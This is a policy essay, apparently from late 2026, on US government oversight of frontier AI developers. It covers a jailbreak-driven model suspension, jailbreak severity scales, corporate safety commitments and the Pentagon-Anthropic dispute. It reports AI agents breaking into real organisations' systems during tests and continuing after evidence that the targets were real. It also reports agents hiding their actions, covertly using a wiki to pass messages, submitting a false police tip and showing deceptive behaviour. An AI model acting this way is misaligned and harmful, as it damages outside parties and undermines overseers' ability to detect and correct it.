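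Anthropic had a lot of money at stake and ran these tests itself, but outside experts largely supported the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings. She concluded that the prompts were for defensive work and did not involve mass exploitation of the model, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Other security experts wrote to the administration that rival models had the same weakness.

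David Sacks, an adviser to the president, disagreed. He said Anthropic had always told people to put safety first but had now put a consumer product ahead of it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Anthropic had made that criticism easier by marketing Mythos as too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who thought that a company describing its product as a munition can expect a government to believe it.

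### How access returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend with fixes. The US testing center and the NSA decided these weren't good enough and asked for more, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests.

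The heads of several agencies gradually approved the changes. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security problems itself, to tell officials about malicious use and to contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

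The suspension affected Anthropic's rivals too. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small set of approved customers after a government request. OpenAI couldn't see the talks between Anthropic and the White House, so it had to hold separate talks to work out what the government would accept.

### The missing threshold

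Anthropic and the government both wanted to stop criminals and hostile states from using the model to break into important systems, but they had no threshold for deciding when a jailbreak was serious enough to withdraw a model. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US testing center agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards could still fall short of the government's standard, which nobody had written down.

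Anthropic and the government seem to have judged Fable 5 against different standards. Anthropic asked what attackers could do with the jailbroken model that they couldn't do with other available tools. That makes sense for one company, because withdrawing its model does little good if attackers can switch to another. The government could ask whether *any* model should provide this help, since it has power over every American developer. Jassy had raised that wider concern, but Lutnick's letter applied only to Anthropic.

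The two sides also lacked a rule about sharing evidence. The government gave Anthropic only a verbal account of the jailbreak, so the company had to guess which report had prompted the order. Officials may have had intelligence about who was trying to obtain Mythos, which would have changed the estimated likelihood of an attack but not the contents of Amazon's report. If so, Anthropic couldn't take that intelligence into account.

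The dispute was about the safeguards around the model, so Trump's order of 2 June would not have settled it even if the order's testing framework had been ready. The classified test might have confirmed that the underlying model was dangerously good at hacking, but Anthropic already said that.

### A scale for jailbreaks

After the models returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from 0, for a finding of no real concern, to 4, for a critical one, and each level is supposed to be several times worse than the last. The level depends on four questions:

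- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily could an attacker learn the technique?

A jailbreak scores 0 if it adds nothing to what existing tools can do. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would therefore probably score 0. Assessors can raise a score if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it.

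With such a scale in June, officials could have said which answer they disputed, and the two sides could have tested it. But the scale builds in Anthropic's side of the main disagreement. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw that month would have been severe, but one that reveals it now scores 0 because every scanner already finds it.

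That makes sense for a known flaw but is more troubling for general hacking skill, because the baseline rises whenever any developer releases a stronger model. A jailbreak's score could then fall from 3 to 0 in a year even if the jailbreak remained just as useful to a criminal. Stelling and colleagues warn about a similar problem in company frameworks, where developers that measure risk against their competitors could all lower their standards together. A government might want a second score that ignores what rival models can do.

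The scale also doesn't account for whether anyone is trying to carry out the attack. Intelligence agencies could estimate this, perhaps as a reason to raise a score, even if they couldn't show the company all of their evidence.

### Sixty-five shared terms

Governments have also tried to agree on what AI terms mean. By November 2023 the EU and the United States had agreed on 65 definitions through their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials from both sides. Andrijanič and Lawler thought such a list could help partners measure and manage risks together. They noted that governments that favoured a "risk-based" approach to AI meant different things by the term.

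A shared vocabulary might have helped a little in June 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly told officials that Amazon's bypass wasn't a real "jailbreak", because it did not let people use the model free of its safeguards, but officials used the word anyway. If both sides had already distinguished a narrow bypass from a universal one, they could have avoided that argument. They would still have had to decide whether a narrow bypass justified taking the model down.

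### Perplexity as a limit

Limits on AI are harder to misunderstand when they are stated in numbers rather than words. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that the limits change over time. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a numerical score, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

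Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better.

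Perplexity has some advantages as a shared measure. It takes little computation and doesn't need experts to judge the answers. It also tends to fall fairly smoothly as developers train larger models on more text, so a company could estimate in advance when it would reach a limit. An agency and a developer should get the same result if they use the same passages and count tokens the same way.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. For instance, a model that practises hacking through reinforcement learning could become a much better hacker while barely improving at predicting newspaper articles. Kaplan expected a perplexity limit to push developers towards more of this training. He also thought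 a developer could easily game the measure by making its model worse at predicting the test passages while leaving its dangerous skills intact.

Human ability is also an awkward reference point for this measure. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models of the time beat people at the task. Those models were far worse than people at most jobs. Developers would therefore have to choose a level well above human performance and explain why that level was the dangerous one.

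Perplexity would have been little use in the June dispute. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, so they would have scored the same on a test of that model's perplexity, although Anthropic thought one was safe enough for the public and the other fit only for trusted organisations. OpenAI's proposal requires adequate safeguards at each limit, but developers and governments would still have to agree on what "adequate" means.

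## Do companies keep promises that cannot be enforced?

Even if developers and governments agreed on what counts as an adequate safeguard, most American arrangements would still depend on companies keeping promises that nobody can enforce. Companies have made such promises to the White House since 2023, and researchers have compared them with what the companies publish. The companies' conduct in 2026 is a harder test, because their models entered other organisations' computers and the companies had to decide whom to tell and when.

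### Scores on the 2023 commitments

Sixteen companies had signed the White House's 2023 voluntary AI commitments by July 2024, when Apple joined. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) examined how far each company could show that it had kept them. The eight commitments were too loosely worded to mark as kept or broken, so the researchers divided them into 30 narrower indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

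The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The top six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety.

Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The signatories had promised to secure the weights, limit staff access to them and watch for disloyal insiders. The average score on this commitment was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged only a little over 50%.

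Some of the zeros are less significant than they appear, because several signatories hardly develop models and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time. A company may also protect its weights well without disclosing how, since a description would help thieves.

Information sharing matters more for joint oversight, but it is hard to assess from public documents. The study divides this commitment into four indicators: sharing with other companies, sharing with governments, having a forum for doing so, and using that forum to discuss risks. A press release can show that a company joined a forum. But to prove that it warned an agency about a dangerous capability, the company might have to publish a confidential warning, which Wang and colleagues note it may lack the authority to do. A zero for sharing with governments could therefore mean that the company shared nothing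 or that it shared information confidentially.

### What the companies promised to tell governments

A company can also keep its promises easily by promising very little. Stelling and colleagues scored the promises in 12 developers' safety frameworks, and the results ranged from 8% to 34%. A company that adopted the best practice of any of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have promised far more by copying one another.

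Many frameworks attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to serious steps like pausing development, and leave unclear who makes the final decision. Promises to inform governments can be just as vague. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it would "aim to share information with appropriate government authorities" if it judged that a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The company would decide whether the risk was material, whether its own measures had mitigated it and which authorities were appropriate, so an official who never heard from the company could not tell whether it had broken its promise.

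Anthropic made a firmer promise in its 2025 policy. It would notify a relevant part of the US government if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection, though a one-line notice would have been enough to keep that promise.

Companies can also rewrite their promises. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had weakened over time without clear justification, and recommended that companies keep a log of changes. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had the best score, loosened its core safety commitments, citing competition and the lack of federal regulation, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026).

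The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on practices beyond those covered by their frameworks. In July 2025, no company scored above a C+.

All these scores depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Wang and colleagues used no leaks or press reports, so a company could raise its score by publishing more without otherwise changing what it did. The scores are most useful for showing which promises are too vague to check, and are little help in predicting what a company will do when something goes wrong. The top scorers, OpenAI in one study and Anthropic in the other, both had models that broke into outside systems in 2026.

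### Twenty visa applications and a false tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

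In one case, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. The model landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, buying anything or entering personal data, but not from submitting forms.

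The tip ended up in spam and never reached homicide investigators, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's report did not name the agencies involved, partly at their request. A State Department official supplied the figure of 20 visa applications and told reporters that Anthropic had informed the department the day before the report came out, as Aydogan recounts. Reviewers had found the applications by reading transcripts of the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

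### The break-ins at Anthropic's test partner

Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than four break-ins it disclosed over the summer. In all four, an outside firm had built a hacking exercise for Claude. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. Claude then broke into real organisations' systems while trying to complete the exercise.

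| What Claude models did in 2026 | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it told those affected | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into outside systems (one incident) | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Broke into outside systems (three incidents) | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Submitted 20 visa applications | May and August | By early October | 8 October | 9 October |
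| Sent a false homicide tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

Anthropic took much longer to find these incidents than to report them. It noticed the false tip after 72 days and told the police nine days later. It disclosed the three break-ins within a week of finding them, but the earliest had happened about three months before. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), so the company could probably have kept quiet about the break-ins for a long time.

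Anthropic began looking only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure two days earlier. It started its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. OpenAI's disclosure thus led directly to Anthropic's. But in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that Anthropic had refused to give them information they had requested, and that the earliest incident it had reported to them had gone unnoticed for roughly three months.

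### A first account that was too kind

Anthropic's July account of the break-ins turned out to be incomplete and too favourable to the company. Anthropic had described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation.

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It had rerun parts of the tests and found that Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when given clearer evidence that the targets were real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The company now blamed two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic conceded that its checks before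 release had not revealed a problem this severe.

The same post disclosed the January break-in. While gathering material for METR's upcoming investigation, staff noticed that the July search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The prospect of an outside review therefore improved the company's own account before METR had reported anything.

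Anthropic publicly corrected its July account when it could have left it alone, which counts in its favour. But a government that had relied on that account would have believed for six weeks that the main remedy was to disconnect a cable.

### OpenAI, Google and the British testers

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

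More came out over the next seven weeks. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report disclosing that its agents had also broken into the company's own systems and that some had tried to hide what they were doing (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked*, 2026). Two independent research firms published reports the same day. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters.

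Some of the later information came from journalists and outside researchers. On 7 September, Nolan reported that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board and that OpenAI had stayed quiet about it for weeks (*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026). Two days later, researchers said the agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026).

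Google seems to have been even slower to disclose an incident. During a security test in May, its Gemini model got into the websites of three real companies. Bot Mutiny cites a September report in The Verge that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says the model stopped each time.

UK AISI, a government tester, had the same kind of trouble. It deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise, and in nine of 43 runs the model did things outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI published its own report on 4 August and no longer gives models internet access by default. OpenAI has also disclosed an incident involving its models in UK AISI's tests.

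### Did the incidents break a promise?

Few of these incidents clearly broke a promise. In 2023 the developers promised to test their models for hacking skills, and many of the break-ins happened while they or their partners were running these tests. None of the eight commitments dealt directly with keeping a model contained during a test. The companies did promise controls against unintended hacking in the White House Accord, but they signed it on 29 September, after all the incidents described here.

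The 2023 commitment to share information about dangerous capabilities comes closer, and weeks of silence about misbehaving agents are hard to reconcile with it. But its scope is unclear. The first version covered models more powerful than "the current industry frontier" and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. The promise probably covers even the small model that sent the false tip if "current" means 2023, but that model falls well outside it if the frontier moves as models improve.

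The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a more direct gap between what a company said and what it did. Anthropic discovered that contractors had been using its models without the usual biological safeguards, so it had to correct an earlier safety report. The company disclosed this itself, but readers of the earlier report had relied on a wrong statement and could not have known it was wrong.

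### Restraint without compulsion

Developers have also withheld models when no law required it. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its hacking ability and gave it only to selected organisations. The company gave up sales to everyone else, but it also gained a good deal of attention for having a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly.

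Anthropic did not fully control access to Mythos Preview. The Next Web reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms used the model outside their assigned work for about two weeks, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes. By June it had released the similarly powerful Fable 5, so the public waited about two months for a model of that power.

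OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it fell short of the company's standards. This is good evidence that an internal test can stop a product, because OpenAI had already planned the release and a delay could help its rivals. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

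EconoTimes reports that in December Anthropic postponed its next large pretraining run until at least January 2027. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers can use a newly trained frontier model. Outsiders will find the promise to delay pretraining easier to judge than most because it includes a date.

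All of these delays were short, and they came from two leading companies. A developer with a lead can lose a month and still be ahead. None of the cases shows what a company would do if its test results required a year's delay, or if a rival were about to overtake it.

### Two resignations

Two employees who left in the autumn of 2026 thought that the companies were not doing enough. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), one of them, the researcher Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged the current models to be low-risk.

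David Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and so was unusually well placed to compare what the company published with what it did. By early October Robinson had quit and called OpenAI's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra gives that reply some support.

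A resignation is not enough to show whether a company broke a promise. People who leave tend to be more worried than those who stay, and those who stay often have shares and careers to protect. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading developers. If many took this advice, the companies would lose some of the people most likely to object before a promise was broken, and outsiders would lose their best witnesses to what happens inside.

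### Competition, carelessness or bad faith?

Competition explains fairly well why companies have weakened their promises. Strict security slows a company's own research but not its rivals', so the low scores on protecting weights are about what one would expect. Anthropic cited competition when it loosened its commitments in February, a convenient explanation that shifted the blame to its rivals and to Congress. But Anthropic has since supported a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing AI development. It would have less reason to do so if it only wanted an excuse, because the approach would bind Anthropic too.

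Competition explains the slow detection less well. Once Anthropic decided to look, it needed about a day to find three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. Such a short search would not have made the company fall behind its competitors. Pressure to release the next model may have drawn attention away from old transcripts, but the simpler explanation is that nobody thought the tests could hurt anyone outside. The fault was carelessness, and Anthropic has mostly described it that way. The company has since introduced live monitoring and set conditions for outside partners, as it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also switched off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that the monitoring works.

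The most troubling failure is staying silent after discovering an incident. OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki for weeks, and Google apparently waited for a reporter to call. Companies may fear losing customers if they admit to such an incident while their rivals say nothing. They may also fear legal trouble, since the Hugging Face breach has already led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. These motives make the silence understandable, but not honest. The delays could also reflect unfinished investigations, like the one behind Anthropic's hasty first account. Showing bad faith would require evidence that managers knew an incident was serious and decided to hide it, or that they made a promise they never meant to keep. The known facts don't establish either for any of the three companies.

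If competition and carelessness are the main reasons companies break these promises, replacing the executives would change little, because their successors would face the same rivals and overlook the same things. A reporting deadline that applied to every developer would remove much of the commercial penalty a company faces for reporting before its rivals do.

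## Can companies trust governments with early access?

Governments can require companies to report incidents by a deadline, but they usually need a company's consent to get early access to an unreleased model. Before agreeing, the company's managers have to consider what officials might do with the model. They can judge a government by its goodwill, ability and integrity, the same grounds on which people trust each other. In 2026 the US government gave developers some reason to doubt all three.

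### Two limits in a contract

The Pentagon once had considerable trust in Anthropic. It gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Military users had their own version of Anthropic's Claude models, Claude Gov. Its terms of use allowed offensive hacking and foreign intelligence work but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits by technical means or see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov.

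In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which covered autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

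On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation Congress created to keep out suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

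Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any with Anthropic. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have stopped a maker of army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Anthropic expected the measures to cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

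### Each side's case

The Pentagon could reasonably object to a supplier that wanted a say in military operations, because a commander facing a swarm of drones can't wait for a company's permission. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said in a court declaration that the company's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits.

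Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's technology in an operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. In the memorandum justifying the label, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, leaving the military reliant on a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

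Anthropic answered that it could not reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government later argued instead that Anthropic could train new versions to fail on purpose. This fear has some basis because testers might miss such a flaw, but they might miss one in any developer's model. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, concluded that of the factors the government relied on, only "trust" was unique to Anthropic.

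Anthropic never disputed that the Pentagon could buy AI elsewhere, but it objected to the punishment, which it considered retaliation for its public criticism. The best evidence for this view may be an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally approved the label. "I think we are very close here", he wrote about their contract talks. Michael would probably not have tried to close a deal with a company he expected to sabotage the Pentagon's weapons.

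### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company had to sue in two courts. In the first rulings, Lin sided with Anthropic in March, but the appeals court in Washington found in April that the balance favoured the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. The appeals court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

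| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The label under a 2010 law, Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The label under a 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
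| Main reason | Officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised work |
| What the Pentagon can do | Choose another supplier, but not ban its contractors from all business with Anthropic | Remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work |

Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, points out that the September case was decided under a different rule from the California case, so the two rulings can both stand. But the judges also disagreed about the role of distrust. Lin held that officials could not impose sweeping penalties on a company mainly because it had criticised them. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges in Washington suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier were reason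 enough to see a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those two judges formed the majority in September.

Their view should worry other developers, because officials can lose trust in a company for reasons largely unrelated to its products. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened the meaning of "supply-chain risk" and left contractors less certain of their position. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main rivals, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

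On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

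The Pentagon has stopped using Claude, the Korean outlet iNews24 reported, citing the BBC (Jeong, 2026). It had planned to stop by the end of August but needed until about October because Claude was part of so many systems, including Maven, a platform that helps the military sort and analyse intelligence.

### What the dispute means for early access

Although the Pentagon dispute was about the terms of a sale, Trump's order covered every agency, including the Commerce Department, which runs the US testing center. The department took some steps to comply. A developer therefore can't assume that a dispute with one part of the government won't affect its dealings with others, including safety testers.

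Testing continued even while Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon. In April, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, its new hacking-capable model, before giving it to anyone outside the company. Government testers also examined Fable 5 before its release in June.

This doesn't show that Anthropic trusted the government's goodwill. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported in May that the leading developers were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps". A developer can see sharing a model as the less dangerous choice without trusting the people who receive it. A company that shares out of fear still gives the government the model, but it may volunteer little else.

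The administration was also divided. Two months after the label, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around it and use Anthropic's new models, according to Axios. In September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Goodwill from one department therefore did not reliably indicate goodwill from another.

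### Customer and overseer

Trump wrote part of the Pentagon's position into policy on 5 June 2026, when he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11). Contracts with national security agencies must now ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) cites a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that links this clause directly to the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant limited waivers when national security requires.

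These terms make sense for a customer, since an army that plans a battle around an AI model can't have the supplier withdraw it that morning. But they could hinder an overseer. If a developer found that a model in military use sometimes invented targets, a safety official would want the company to replace it at once. Under the memorandum, the company would first need approval, perhaps from the officers who had come to rely on the model.

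Officials in the two roles also see a developer's limits on how people use its models differently. An overseer would normally welcome such limits, but in the Anthropic dispute the government, as a customer, treated them as a threat. Fudan's analysis concludes that developers have less and less room to keep their own limits in national security contracts.

Some officials oversee AI models that their own agencies also use. The director of the NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models. According to reporting cited in Fudan's analysis, the NSA kept using an early version of Mythos after the Pentagon had labelled its maker a risk. Such a model is valuable for the agency's own cyber operations, so a developer that sends the NSA a model for testing has to trust the agency not to use it in them.

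Michael is another example. In March he wrote a memorandum calling Anthropic hostile, and in October he took on building the system through which AI companies are to report their incidents. He may run it fairly, but an Anthropic lawyer will remember the memorandum when deciding how much to put in a report.

Being a customer can also make the government a better overseer. Agencies that depend on a model have their own reasons to want it to be reliable, and under NSPM-11 their AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A large buyer can insist on tests that no law requires. Officials also have reason to hesitate before punishing a company whose product they need, which may be why the memorandum allows waivers.

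That protection is getting weaker. The memorandum directs agencies to buy from several developers so that they don't depend on any one. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, to use their AI on its classified networks. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was testing versions of frontier models adapted for military use. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. With more suppliers, the Pentagon can more easily do without one that objects.

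### A testing center without a permanent head

The US testing center has skilled testers, who have found ways past the safeguards of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its main weaknesses are its size and its turnover. If each specialist cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, the center's entire budget of $10 million a year would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

In April 2026 the center's director lost the job within days of being hired, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the resignation left the center without permanent leadership at a delicate moment for federal technology policy. The head of NIST, the center's parent institute, has been acting director since then.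 Other staff have also left.

This turnover creates practical problems for developers. Suppose a company agrees with a director that testers will keep a model on an isolated computer and report any flaw to the company first. If that director leaves, the company has to hope that the next one interprets the agreement the same way. Trust between institutions often depends on a few people who have worked together before, and in 2026 the leading developers had little time to get to know anyone who ran the center.

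The NSA has far more money and staff than the testing center, and few organisations know more about hacking. But if the center loses its specialists in biology or chemistry, the NSA can't simply take over their work.

### The end of public reports

A testing body shows integrity when its findings follow from the evidence and it holds every company to the same standard. Public reports let outsiders check both, but the US testing center stopped publishing its reports in 2026. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Nobody disputes that the reports stopped, but the claim that officials ordered the center to stop is based on an unconfirmed account.

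A developer might welcome the silence because flaws in its models no longer become public, but it also can no longer see how the center treats its competitors. If testers ask OpenAI for another week with a model, OpenAI can't tell whether they asked Google for the same.

The reports about who now directs the center's staff rely mainly on anonymous sources. In October, Reuters relayed a report in The Information, citing a White House official, that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center, which would mean the White House had been involved in running it since about April.

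In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They did not want to be named because they feared consequences for people who still worked there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The former officials' account differs in detail from that of the official quoted in October, who defended the move. Because these sources had different interests, their agreement on the main point makes it more credible, though neither account is proof.

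Critics fear that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while a company out of favour fears that officials might exaggerate a flaw to punish it. Both fears arise because a tester who answers to politicians may find it hard to give them an unwelcome result. No public evidence shows that the White House has changed a finding, but with the reports gone, such evidence would be hard to find.

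Closer ties could also help the center by bringing it more prominence and perhaps more money, an argument ABC News notes. The White House official quoted in October blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders nearer to where officials make decisions about AI. This is a fair point, because a small unit inside a standards institute may find a serious danger and fail to get anyone powerful to listen. Someone who works for Kratsios could probably reach the president's staff the same day.

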